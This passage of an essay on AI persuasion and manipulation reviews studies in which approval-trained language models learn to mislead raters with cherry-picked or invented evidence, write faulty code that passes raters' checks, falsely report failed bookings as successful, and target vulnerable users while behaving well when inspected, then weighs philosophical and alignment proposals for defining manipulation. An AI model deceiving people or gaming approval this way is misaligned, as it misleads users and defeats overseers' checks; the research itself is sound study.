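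Short experiments are therefore good evidence about steering during a single conversation, but weak evidence about where people end up after long instruction. They show that an informer can choose which way many uncertain people move. That would hold for long instruction only if people remained similarly dependent on one source, with little chance to check it. The trial with two booklets would test reflective verdicts much more directly, especially if the same informer wrote both.

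### Training a system to win approval

In the persuasion experiments, somebody told the AI which side to take. A system can also learn to steer people from being trained on their approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a system's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and adjust the system so that the second model scores its answers highly. This amounts to a search for answers that people approve of, so it has the weakness Armstrong pointed out in such searches.

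Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how often raters approved a model's answers with how often the answers were correct. The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and defended its choice, and raters had three minutes to judge each answer. Training increased approval by 6 or 9 percentage points, depending on the reward, while the model's accuracy barely changed. To see whether training had made errors more convincing, the researchers looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With one reward, raters accepted 41% of these wrong answers before training and 65% after.

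The trained model supported wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. In a programming task, it learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests raters tended to use. Nobody had designed the rewards to encourage deception.

These results concern hurried judgement. The researchers took the correct answers from several readers who had no time limit, so the raters would presumably avoid most of their mistakes on the passages if they had more time. But on a question with no answer key, nobody could tell whether an approved answer deserved approval. Training on approval could then keep raising the system's ratings without anyone noticing that its answers had become worse.

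Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on feedback from users simulated by another language model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. When a booking tool failed, the trained model claimed that the booking had succeeded or raised doubts about whether the user should travel. When simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. Raising doubts and leaving out drawbacks require no false statements.

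When only 2% of the simulated users in a therapy setting would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them and behaved properly with everyone else. An inspector who sampled a few dozen conversations could easily miss this. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not flag the trained models, and using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues made the vulnerable users fairly easy to spot, because the background text implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users give less obvious clues, but a system with a long record of their conversations has many more clues to use.

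Later findings suggest that the problem extends beyond small models in laboratories. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users, and later said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues shows a similar pattern in models adjusted for persuasion. Among open-source models, choosing the reply with the greatest predicted effect on opinion reduced the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points.

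Developers can also build in resistance to steering. In the final conspiracy study, the researchers told four recent models to promote a theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory or refused, and belief fell by 14 points. The direction in which participants moved thus depended on which company's model they talked to. This safeguard looks like a success on false conspiracy theories, but on a question where nobody knows the answer, it would let the developer's view influence the user's verdict.

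### Predicting the verdict instead

An AI system could avoid steering the asker by predicting what she would conclude without telling her anything. Instructing her along one path would affect how she responded to a second, but a system could simulate both paths separately. If the simulations were accurate enough, it could estimate the full range of verdicts she might reach without changing her opinions.

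There is some evidence that models can predict how people's opinions change, but it falls well short of showing that they can predict a person's considered judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to choose persuasive replies, and its choices produced small gains in persuasion, so it must have predicted something about how people respond. The size of the gains doesn't show how accurate the model was, because it also depended on how much the replies differed. Predicting which of 12 replies will move a person most is also much easier than predicting what she will think after a year of study.

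Simulated reasoning also has its own problem, because a language model's stated beliefs can depend on the order of the evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. Every model changed its stated probability by more than the evidence justified. When the researchers reordered the same evidence, they found that some models also gave more weight to whichever results came first. Writing out reasoning before answering reduced this primacy effect but did not necessarily remove it.

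Training a model to give accurate probabilities didn't guarantee consistency. Of the trained versions, the one with the best overall forecasts had the largest primacy effect, about 1 deciban. A deciban is a unit of evidence that multiplies the odds by about 1.26, enough to turn a probability of 50% into about 56%. That is a small error on most questions, but it could reverse a verdict near the threshold.

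The way a question is asked can also change the answer. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave language models a few points on a hidden curve and asked them to predict others. The predictions changed with the wording of the instructions and with whether the researchers asked for each value separately or all of them together. The order in which the points arrived could also change the state a language model ended in, but it did not affect the final state of a standard statistical method. The researchers asked for quick answers without written reasoning, so models that reason at length might be more consistent.

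Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Ask WhAI*, came closer to predicting an expert's verdict. They had GPT-4o play several medical specialists examining a child with sudden psychiatric symptoms after an infection. The simulated paediatrician's belief that the infection was responsible depended on the order in which the other specialists had seen the child. The infection explanation also came up sooner when the first request was for ten possible diagnoses rather than for a stance on that explanation. The test was small, with six orders and three runs, and the order wasn't the only thing that changed, because an earlier specialist could request a laboratory test whose result later specialists then saw. The same happens with real patients, whose first doctor influences what evidence the next one has.

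If a person would give extra weight to whatever she heard last, an accurate simulation of her should too, so order sensitivity isn't always a fault in a prediction. But a model's own order effects may differ from hers. Igoe and colleagues found primacy effects in models, whereas people who judge mixed evidence step by step usually show recency effects. A system that reasoned through the evidence itself and reported the result as hers could therefore get the direction of the order effect wrong.

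Even a system that could simulate a person perfectly would have to choose a path, because the verdict V(h, p) depends on both the person h and the path p. The question "What would she conclude if she knew more?" leaves open which facts she would learn first, who would explain them and when she would stop. A system trained on many real changes of mind still has to make these choices, and it will favour the kinds of path in its data, which might be short conversations with paid survey participants.

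The choice of path does no harm if every admissible path leads to the same verdict. The system could look for signs of such agreement by simulating many paths, but finding it would be weak evidence if the same mistaken habits affected every simulation. If the paths disagree, someone has to decide which ones to include and how to weight them, as with any report of how verdicts vary.

The system's prediction may also depend on the order in which it receives information about the person. Suppose it reads a committee member's speeches about conservation before her speeches about jobs. If it gives more weight to what it reads first, it may predict that she would oppose the mine, and it might predict the opposite after reading the same speeches in reverse order. Testing the system with both orders would expose this problem but would not establish which prediction was right.

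Researchers could already test short-term predictions by giving a system what each participant in the first conspiracy study wrote beforehand and asking it to predict that person's final rating after each type of conversation. Accurate predictions would average about 69 for conversations in favour of the theories and about 43 for conversations against them. If the system had to predict one rating per participant without knowing which conversation they would have, its best guesses would average about 56. That is almost exactly the participants' average starting rating, so it would wrongly suggest that talking to the AI had hardly changed anyone's mind.

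## What separates informing a person from manipulating them?

An account of reflective verdicts can ban lies, threats and drugs and still allow nearly everything the mining company might do to the planning committee. The company would present true findings in accurate words, but it would choose the findings, the words and the order for their effect on the committee. Ruling this out requires a definition of manipulation. Philosophers have proposed several, and AI researchers have looked for one that a machine could apply.

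A single case can test them. A philosophy teacher believes it is wrong for a bystander to turn the trolley onto one man to save five. She knows that people judge this more harshly if they have first considered pushing a man in front of the trolley, so she teaches the pushing case first. She says nothing false, presents arguments on both sides and pressures no one. Her student concludes, as she expected, that turning the trolley is wrong. If she had taught the cases in the other order, he would have approved of turning it.

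### Four accounts and one teacher

Robert Noggle's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most definitions of manipulation into those that treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. A more recent account by Michael Klenk treats it as a kind of carelessness.

Subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, bypasses reason completely. The teacher doesn't bypass her pupil's reason, because the pupil thinks hard about both cases. On a looser version of the account, any influence that works by something other than reasons is manipulative. That makes the teacher manipulative, because the order of two lessons is not a reason. But it also makes a candidate who dresses well for an interview manipulative, and every other teacher too, because lessons have to come in some order.

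Defenders of "nudges", small changes to how a choice is presented, have argued that because some influence is inevitable, choosing one influence over another is not manipulative. Noggle replies with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but who deliberately bumps a rival job candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, the teacher had to choose some order, but she could have done so without aiming for a particular verdict.

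Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person is not, and could not easily become, aware of. This fits the case of a pupil who has never heard of order effects, but it misses nagging and guilt trips, which people usually notice. Alan Strudler suggests a related test, that an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person does not know about it. The teacher could apply this test by telling the pupil why she started with the push. If he then changed his mind, her influence had depended on his ignorance. If he did not, she would pass the test, but perhaps only because the effect was strong. Similarly, Knobe still has conflicting intuitions about the disease problem even though he knows about them.

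Moti Gorin argues that a manipulator can work by getting his victim to reason. In his example, James will inherit a fortune if Jacques dies, and he knows that Jacques would see no point in living if God did not exist. James gives Jacques arguments against God's existence that James thinks are good. Jacques follows them, accepts the conclusion and kills himself, as James had hoped. If this is manipulation, a rule that allows only good arguments will not prevent it.

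The trickery accounts start from deception, which gives someone a false belief. Many extend this to any faulty state of mind, such as misplaced guilt or attention to the wrong thing. On these accounts, someone can manipulate with true statements alone. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, describes someone who sells a house by emphasizing that it has needed no repairs for ten years, when it will clearly need plenty in the next six months. The seller has not lied, but a naive buyer comes away with a false belief.

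Whether the teacher has done something similar depends on whether her pupil is now attending to the wrong thing. The push drew his attention to the chain of events from the act to a man's death. If the chain matters morally, she improved his attention, and if it does not, she distorted it. So under a definition that uses an objective standard of faultiness, we can't classify her lesson without first answering the trolley problem. Other definitions use the influencer's own standard. Under these, the teacher did not manipulate her pupil, because she thinks the chain matters, but a colleague who thought it irrelevant and gave the same lesson to win a bet would have manipulated him. Anne Barnhill thinks that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose standard counts.

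The teacher may still have caused one plainly false belief. If the pupil assumes she chose the order for clarity, he is wrong about her intentions. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Telling the pupil her purpose would correct his belief, but it would not tell him what he would have thought after the other order, or whether to prefer that verdict.

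Accounts of manipulation as pressure cover cases like a doctor who lets a patient see that she will be upset if he refuses a drug. The teacher might have similar power over the pupil if she marked his essays, but she doesn't use it here. Most philosophers who write about pressure count it as only one form of manipulation, so she could still be manipulating him without it. Joel Rudinow's definition combines deception with playing on a supposed weakness. Whether the teacher has played on a weakness depends on whether the pupil's sensitivity to order is one, which again depends on whether the chain matters.

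On Klenk's account, a manipulator tries to influence someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them. A teacher who starts with the push because it brings out a feature that pupils tend to miss is not manipulating them, but she is manipulating them if she starts there because it works and would have started with the switch, or a sad film, if that had worked better. Klenk's account fits the case best because it explains why the same lesson can be good teaching from one person and manipulation from another.

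Klenk's account does much less to protect the pupil's verdict. Both teachers give the same lesson, and the pupil reaches the same verdict, which he would not have reached if the order had been different. If the careless teacher were excluded from the admissible paths, a careful teacher who was sure of her view could still steer him just as easily. Klenk's account does bear on AI systems trained to win approval, because that training rewards whatever people approve of, whether or not it shows them a reason. It is less clear whether a system can be careless in his sense, but a developer who trains one that way can be.

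Sunstein doubts that any single definition covers everything people call manipulation, and Felicia Ackerman argues that no feature on the usual list is either necessary or sufficient for it. People can manage without a definition because they can judge case by case, but the lack of one is a bigger problem for someone who has to write a rule for a machine.

### Baselines for a machine

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, reviewed the available definitions of manipulation and found none he could use. He studies how to give good motives to future AI systems built on principles like the brain's. He worries that a system motivated both to make people feel good and to respect their norms could satisfy both motives by gradually changing the norms until people welcomed a future of pure pleasure. So he wants what John Wentworth,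 another AI safety researcher, calls a "True Name" for manipulation, a definition precise enough to hold up when a capable system searches for ways around it.

**What the person would want if the system had done nothing.** *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (Max Harms, 2024) tries to define corrigibility, roughly the disposition of an AI system to let people correct it or shut it down. Harms said he could not formally separate good counsel from manipulation. As a stopgap, he proposed comparing a person's values with what they would have been if the system had done nothing, and penalizing the system for any difference. He admitted that this would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as one extreme and the failure to offer helpful counsel as the opposite one. A system that followed Harms's rule would avoid manipulating people by failing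 to offer them helpful counsel.

Byrnes objected that even plain true information can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he meant terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, and not the plans that serve them. In his view, the system may tell a listener that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there. It should not change how much the listener cares about pigs by telling intense stories about pigs' suffering, unless another pressure had already shifted the listener's values and the stories would shift them back. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but said he had no idea how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of system he studies.

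The distinction is also harder to draw than the shop example suggests. Suppose two people learn that pigs suffer in crowded sheds. The first has always cared about anything that can suffer, so the fact changes only her plans. The second has cared only about people and dogs, and the fact leads him to care about pigs too. Harms's rule would let the system tell her but not him, and many people could not say in advance which of the two they resemble. The trolley lesson is even harder to classify. The pupil might say it changed what he values or showed him what he had valued all along, and he could give the second description after either order.

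On one definition, a system counsels someone when it moves them towards the conclusion an idealized copy of them would reach alone with unlimited time, and manipulates them when it moves them away from it. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering, but he doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result and asks whether a person might go mad given infinite time.

The definition assumes that a person's range, R(h, A), contains only one verdict. If it contains both "yes" and "no", moving the person towards either would count as counsel by one path and manipulation by another. The definition is also circular, because the range depends on the set A of admissible paths, and anyone who wants A to exclude manipulation must already know what manipulation is. Requiring the person to think alone avoids this circularity, but being alone also affects verdicts, and solitary thinkers tend to find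 reasons for what they already believe.

The definition would also permit some lies. A teacher could invent a survey of experts to make the pupil condemn the switch sooner, as long as he would eventually have condemned it on his own. A more modest version is still useful. If no reasonable choice of A leads a person to think that paperclips matter more than people, a system that brings them to think so has probably manipulated them. But this version does not apply to questions on which good paths lead to different verdicts, and those are the questions on which an informer can steer a person with true statements.

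One approach is for the system to supply relevant information without optimizing for any particular verdict. This matches the common feeling that information is suspect when someone has designed it to push us toward a chosen conclusion. Byrnes rejects this approach because he wants advanced systems to discover surprising things, especially about AI safety, and explain them. Nobody explains a strange idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. Byrnes would like the system to act like a disagreeable expert who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for better explanations. Such a system would be optimizing the listener's beliefs, which affect their desires.

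A commenter on his post suggested separating understanding from agreement. The system would work to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments, and would not adjust its explanations to get them to the conclusion. One test of understanding would be to ask the pupil to state each side's case until its supporters accepted his version. He could pass this test and still approve of the switch. This seems the most promising of the definitions, because it gives the informer a target other than the verdict. But it doesn't settle the order in which to present the material. An informer who chose the clearest order without considering the verdict would still affect it, so the verdict would be path-dependent even though nobody had steered it.

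Another commenter proposed looking at how much the outcome depends on the listener. A system that manipulates people into wanting a world of pink ponies will tailor its arguments so that everyone ends up wanting ponies, even people who hate horses. When a system gives counsel instead, nobody can predict the outcome without knowing the listener. Researchers could measure this by checking whether people who begin with different values reach different verdicts. But an arithmetic teacher also wants every pupil to reach the same sum, and the commenter accepted that good advice should sometimes make people converge. The measure works only where no single answer is right for everyone, and a manipulative system can claim that there is one.

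### When the system can change the yardstick

All of these baselines use one version of a person to judge a change in that person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) formally studies which version to use. A reward function assigns each outcome a number for how much someone wants it, and most methods for training AI systems assume it stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it change over time, partly in response to what the system does. They compared eight standards a system might then use, and found that each either allowed influence people might not want or was too cautious.

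An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a system recommends either books or videos to a woman for ten years. At first she would rate a year of books at 6 and a year of videos at 4. After one year of videos, she would instead rate videos at 9 and books at 2. If the system recommended only books, her tastes would not change.

| Whose ratings count | Ten years of books | Ten years of videos | Better plan |
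|---|---|---|---|
| Hers at the time | 60 | 85 | Videos |
| Hers at the start | 60 | 40 | Books |
| Hers at the end | 60 | 90 | Videos |

The first standard rewards the system for changing her tastes, since the change lowers her ratings for only one year. The third rewards it even more, because her later self approves of the whole decade, including the year she disliked. The second protects her from any change. Requiring a plan to be better by both her old and new tastes doesn't help, because the old favour books by 60 to 40 and the new favour videos by 90 to 20.

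She could instead take a philosophy course, find it dull at first, and after a year prize it above anything else. Her ratings could be identical in the two cases, so any rule based only on ratings must treat the course and the videos alike. Something else must make one an education and the other a trap, such as how the change happened or what she would have said about it beforehand.

A system that looks only one year ahead would recommend books, since 6 is more than 4, and would have no reason to try to change her tastes. Carroll and colleagues found that shorter horizons can partly reduce unwanted influence, but shorter horizons don't remove it. If she rated the first year of videos at 6.1, the system would recommend them and her tastes would change anyway, even though that change played no part in the choice.

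### Does the idea rest on a mistake about free will?

Byrnes thinks these definitions keep failing because people intuitively treat a person's will as something that causes actions but has no causes itself. When Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people attribute the act to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's, and call it manipulation. The concepts of empowerment, corrigibility and responsibility depend on the same intuition. The intuition is false, since every decision has causes, including biology and circumstance, and Byrnes suspects that no precise definition underlies it.

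He adds that the intuition also depends on approval. People call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't, and books on the subject have titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. Both points lead him to worry that the better a capable machine can predict people, the more they will resemble any other object that responds to pushes, and the less sense it will make to ask whether a decision was really theirs. A system that disliked manipulating people might keep that dislike but relabel what it was doing as inspiration.

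Several replies to the post accept that the ordinary notion is muddled but argue that much of it can be kept. One commenter defined the deceptive cases without mentioning free will, as those in which a speaker tells a listener falsehoods or half-truths that predictably give the listener wrong beliefs, and the listener acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the speaker's preferences. Byrnes answered that a confused notion and a precise one can overlap, and that arguing over whether they are "really" the same is pointless. The commenter's definition covers Bob and the button well. It covers the trolley lesson only if the pupil's wrong belief about the teacher's motives is enough, and a teacher who announced her motives could steer the pupil without causing any such belief.

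Wentworth argued that a precise notion of non-manipulation must exist, without saying what it is. General intelligence seems to work by splitting problems into smaller ones and handing them to parts of itself. If each part could do its own job by taking over the others, the whole would never finish anything complicated, so a capable system must have some way for its parts not to manipulate one another. Byrnes doubted that the parts are so separate, comparing the process to studying one patch of a painting while keeping the rest in mind. The parts of a system also differ from its users. A part receives its task from the whole, so there is a settled goal to protect. Similarly, Byrnes argued that a system that wants paperclips would resist any change to its goal because the change would mean fewer paperclips. People are still working out what they want, which makes it hard to distinguish helping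 them from steering them.

A further reply replaced manipulation with the idea of a legitimate change of mind, using a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. If a person trusts the way their opinion will develop, then

P(H, given that my later probability for H will be x) = x

People don't extend this trust to everything. They expect to forget what they had for lunch, and they discount what they will think when drunk. Someone may refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more.

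Suppose the pupil knows beforehand that starting with the push would leave him 30 percent confident that the bystander may turn the trolley, that starting with the switch would leave him 70 percent confident, and that the teacher will toss a coin to decide which comes first. By the principle, if he trusts both later opinions, he must now be 30 percent confident given heads and 70 percent given tails. But a coin toss has no bearing on the ethics of trolleys, so his confidence should be the same either way. He therefore cannot regard both orders as legitimate. The principle does not determine which he should distrust, and he may have to distrust both. The commenter who proposed this account expected the full answer to be as complicated as human values. Byrnes agreed that "legitimate" was a better word but did not find in it the definition he wanted.

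Others would let people judge for themselves where the line falls. One commenter wrote that influence a person consents to is therapy or coaching, but another pointed out that many people who consent to coaching later feel that the coach manipulated them. Asking people afterwards is no better, since someone who has been successfully brainwashed will be glad of it. A third commenter suggested that the system should tell users about anything it does that they might consider manipulative, so that they could veto it. The objection was that a capable system could influence whether users asked and how the answer sounded. An outside observer might call the conversation manipulative while the user saw nothing wrong. The proposal therefore depends on the system's honesty, and it works best for users who ask early, before the system has had much chance to shape what they would object to.

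### The advertisement and its neighbours

Christiano and colleagues try to avoid defining manipulation. Their method for eliciting a system's knowledge cannot distinguish a clever plan that a person does not understand from random noise, so they don't ask the system to report subtle manipulation. They rely instead on such manipulation being rare, so its results should look unusual compared with those of similar actions.

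In the paperclip marketer case, suppose the viewer could have watched any of 1,000 advertisements and has no preference among them. A system predicts that only one would make him love paperclips. The test averages over all 1,000 versions of him, so the version who loves paperclips hardly counts, even if the viewer actually saw the advertisement that has this effect. The test doesn't require anyone to know how the advertisement works, or even that it was manipulative.

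The same averaging is meant to stop a system from earning good ratings by making people easy to please. Christiano and colleagues want people in one possible future to evaluate another, so that a system cannot raise a future's score by changing the people in it. This removes a reason to steer people, but the viewer still sees only one advertisement and ends up with one opinion.

Christiano and colleagues give a case where the test goes wrong. Suppose that slightly different mixtures of gases in the air would each slowly drive people mad, without obvious symptoms. A system that imagined many possible atmospheres would find that people stayed sane in only a few, and would discard sanity as the outlier. They propose letting an argument override the average, for example that one situation most resembles the conditions people are adapted to. The fact that a situation would have happened by default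 does not count as such an argument.

The answer also depends on how the system weights the possibilities. A commenter on Byrnes's post considered experiences that would change how much someone cares about cats compared with dogs. If the experiences push equally in both directions, the average stays where the person started. But if one experience would move them one unit towards cats and nothing would move them towards dogs, giving equal weight to having it and never having it moves the average half a unit towards cats. The experience deserves less weight if having it would take an elaborate and unlikely arrangement, and more if avoiding it would take one.

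The trolley pupil shows a further limit of the test. With two cases to teach there are two orders, and neither is an outlier. With the switch, the loop, the push and the surgeon there are 24 orders, and the push comes before the switch in exactly half of them. If only the order of those two mattered, the average would be an even split. The test protects people from conclusions that almost no path leads to, but it would miss an informer who chooses between conclusions that many paths lead to.

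Wei Dai asked Christiano why the test would not also filter out good arguments. A friend might give someone an excellent argument that hardly anyone else would have thought of, and it might change their values as much as the advertisement did. Christiano conceded that, if everything worked, the test would remove anything in the environment that significantly changed a person's values without their specifically wanting it. People specifically want food rather than a random arrangement of atoms, so the test would not remove their meals. They can likewise have preferences about which arguments they hear. But if they cannot decide whether a friend is helping or manipulating them, or even define the difference, they can't rely on the method to do so.

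Dai had thought the proposal was more ambitious, and suggested the report make clear that letting good arguments through would need further ideas. Christiano doubted that one mechanism could solve both problems. He said that without such a mechanism, people could reflect separately until they were wise enough to judge whom to listen to, deal only with people they already trusted, or commit early to not using powerful AI advisers, though he thought the time for such commitments was quickly running out.

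## Can the process of informing be set up so that no one steers it?

People may be able to set things up so that no one can manipulate them, even if they cannot define manipulation. For example, a lottery organizer who mixes numbered balls in public has little chance of choosing the winner, and people can see this without a theory of cheating. Several proposals aim to protect a course of instruction in a similar way, each by taking a different choice away from the informer.

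### Delegating to tomorrow's self

In the chain that Christiano and colleagues propose, a person judges only what might happen to her over the next 24 hours, not the distant future. An AI system predicts what she would be like tomorrow after each of many actions it could take, and she picks the version of herself she would most trust with the next decision. In their example, she prefers the version that exists if the system locks the door, because the version that exists if it doesn't will miss a meal. The chosen version then picks among her own possible successors, and so on for a very long time. The last person in the chain understands far more than the first, and the system decides what to do today by predicting how much that last person would like the result.

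Each choice should be easy because it needs no new concepts. A member of the planning committee may have no idea whether the aliens matter morally, but she can tell that she would rather trust herself after a good night's sleep and a day's reading than after a day without food. She may also pick someone else, for example if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely. If a comparison is difficult, two AI systems could argue over which delegate she should choose.

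Christiano and colleagues require the system to keep people safe, gather influence on their behalf, and let them use that influence once they know what they want. They don't expect it to know in any detail what the last person in the chain will think. They assume that the system can gather influence while keeping people safe and fairly happy, that it is acceptable for AI systems mostly to wait and take care of the basics by present moral standards, and that the people in the chain are basically reasonable. The system also has to answer questions about predicted futures honestly, which is the problem their report leaves open.

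Christiano (2012) had tried a more abstract approach in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving a machine a way to work out its goal instead of the goal itself. Christiano did not think his version was adequate, but he believed it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. It defined the goal as the output of a program that would take an extremely long time to run, and it relied on hypothetical people very unlike real ones. He later argued for changing it because a system that was good at acquiring power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and because people in such strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

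The newer version uses people who live ordinary lives under the system's protection, and in the chain the person herself chooses the path, one day at a time. In contrast, whoever writes a program about hypothetical people has to describe their surroundings, and so chooses much of what they will learn.

### How small errors add up

Christiano and colleagues accept that a small error at each step could lead the whole chain to a bad outcome. If each day's choice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a mistake that no later self would notice, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 31% over ten years (3,650 choices) and about 67% over thirty. They reply that ordinary life already carries the same risk, and that people in the chain can be as cautious about how they change as they would be without AI.

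This reply works well for errors that happen by chance, but less well for errors that somebody causes. Suppose a person's opinion shifts by one unit each day, too little for anyone to notice. If chance decides the direction each day, after ten years her opinion will typically be about 60 units from where it started. If an informer pushes it the same way every day, it will be 3,650 units away. Each daily choice looks equally harmless in both cases. Few people in ordinary life have had an informer that patient and skilled.

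She could guard against slow drift by asking the system to describe her in ten years and objecting if she disliked the description. But the further ahead she looks, the less she will understand, and she might reject a later self who had simply learned something. If she looks only one day ahead, the comparison is easy, but the drift is almost invisible.

The chain also leaves her verdict as path-dependent as before. Suppose she has no preference between spending Monday evening with a friend who supports the mine and spending it with one who opposes it. The two versions of her that could result on Tuesday seem equally trustworthy, but they may choose different company on Wednesday, and their later selves may never agree again. Nobody steers her if a coin decides which friend she sees, but the system may be steering her if it decides which evenings to offer.

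### Judging before or after

In Christiano and colleagues' basic design, people look at predicted futures and say which is best before the system acts. A developer could instead ask people after they have lived through the events, when they would know much more about the result. One reader of the report argued that this would bring the manipulation back, because a system could get good ratings by changing the people who give them. For example, the viewer who came to love paperclips would rate the advertisement very highly.

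Suppose the mining company offers ten committee members a month-long residential course. The system predicts that nine of them will come home in favour of the mine and will stop talking to colleagues who oppose it. After reading this prediction, two of the ten want to go. If all ten went, nine would be glad afterwards. A system would run the course if it were rewarded based on members' ratings afterwards, but not if it were rewarded based on their ratings in advance.

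Advance judgement works only if the judges understand the future they are judging. The same reader pointed out that a future with advanced AI might have unfamiliar technologies, ideologies and social norms. The judges might be unable to tell whether people in it were happy because things had gone well or because something had made them easy to please. The judges might then ask the predicted people whether they were happy, and rate the future by their answers. That rating would still come before the event, but it would rest entirely on the opinions of people whom the event had changed.

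This can also happen without anyone deciding to defer. If the judges' evidence about each future consists of reports its inhabitants would write, the judges will approve of any future where those reports are cheerful. They need plainer evidence, such as whether people in that future eat normal food, breathe normal air and live as they normally would.

Christiano agreed with most of this. He said his group called the bad outcomes "flourishing-prime" because they would be hard to tell from flourishing. But he thought the judgements could stay easy, since nobody in 2022 has to assess 2030. Somebody in 2029 can do that, once somebody in 2028 has approved of 2029. He found this a little frightening, though no worse than the way people already plan the coming year. Judging in advance therefore depends on the delegation chain and is just as exposed to slow drift.

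The people in the chain may also have a conflict of interest. When they judge possible futures, they may look for signs that one is their own and prefer it. Christiano himself raised a related case, in which someone who realizes that an early step was a mistake might not report it because correcting it would mean that she never existed.

Earlier selves are also poor judges of some changes. A devout man who learned that a history course would end his faith might refuse to take it, whether or not the history was accurate. If only his earlier self decides, he keeps any errors that make him unwilling to learn.

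### A list of approved influences

A person could decide in advance what she wants to influence her and have an AI system keep out the rest. Christiano has described his own hopes in roughly these terms. A committee member might approve the university library, two newspapers and conversations with her sister. The system could then exclude a message from the mining company without anyone having to prove that it was manipulative.

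An AI system could enforce her list if it were as capable as those trying to evade it. Christiano has argued that recognizing a harmful message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. An attacker who writes many messages and sends the most effective has to predict the effect of each, and an equally capable defender can make the same predictions. But the defender still needs her list to know which changes of mind she would accept.

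Approving a source also doesn't determine what she will see from it. Whoever ranks the library's search results could steer her using only sources she has approved. She could approve individual items instead, but she would have to know what was in them.

In a discussion of Christiano's post *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Wei Dai worries that the approved sources are themselves competing. The post is about preventing rivalry from deciding what people come to value. Christiano imagines that Alice and Bob let AI systems make money, fight wars and keep them safe while they work out what they want. Afterwards, they tell the systems how to use whatever influence the systems have gained. He acknowledges that persuasion doesn't fit this division, because talking to other people is essential to thinking things through but also creates opportunities for manipulation.

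Dai replied that people's thinking and speech already serve largely to signal intelligence, loyalty or wealth, which win them status, allies and mates. On this view, a committee member who approves of her colleagues' influence is approving of influence from people who want to impress her and one another. Letting AI systems do the competing might not help, because it is unclear why people would keep discussing things without that motive, or how well they would do it.

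He also suggested that competition may have kept human reasoning as good as it is. In his account, today's standards of argument come from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to raise their living standards. Without such pressure, standards might drift at random, as fashions in clothing do. Christiano agreed that competition is an important check and that losing it is frightening, but he doubted that lasting decline would be widespread.

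Neither Dai nor Christiano had strong evidence. Dai guessed that bad deliberation would waste more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano put the loss at about 10% from mistakes that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. Dai described people close to him who had become certain that an American election had been stolen using hacked voting machines, but he conceded that this was evidence of present, not permanent, decline.

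Much depends on whether people can revise their lists. Christiano was most worried about people using AI to commit themselves permanently to a mistaken view, and he favoured restricting some binding commitments. Such restrictions would make an error in a list less harmful, though anyone revising the list would be influenced by what it had already let through. Dai writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. He thinks this could take decades, in which case people will have to write their lists long before anyone knows how to write a good one.

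### Setting informers against each other

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, usually a person who knows less than they do, picks the winner. Developers can use the judge's decisions to train the systems. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so honest arguments would tend to win.

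Two matched sides cancel much of the influence a single informer would have. If the mining company's system leaves out a finding about the aliens, its opponent can supply it, and both can search thousands of presentations for the best one. Suppose either system could multiply a judge's odds by 8 in its own direction. From even odds, the company's system alone would move her to 89% in favour of the mine, and its opponent alone would move her to 11%. If she hears both, she stays at 50%.

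An advantage that one side has regardless of skill does not cancel out. If speaking second multiplies the odds in a side's favour by 1.5, the judge of an otherwise balanced debate ends at 60% for whichever side speaks second, so the speaking order decides close questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had debaters write at the same time within each round because earlier work had found such a bias. They also used each debate twice, with the arguments in opposite orders.

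The debaters may also be better at arguing for one side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI debaters persuade more effectively when their position matches their own beliefs. Its judges were language models, so people may respond differently. But if the result holds for human judges, two copies of the same system, though equal in ability, will not be equally persuasive on any question where the system leans one way.

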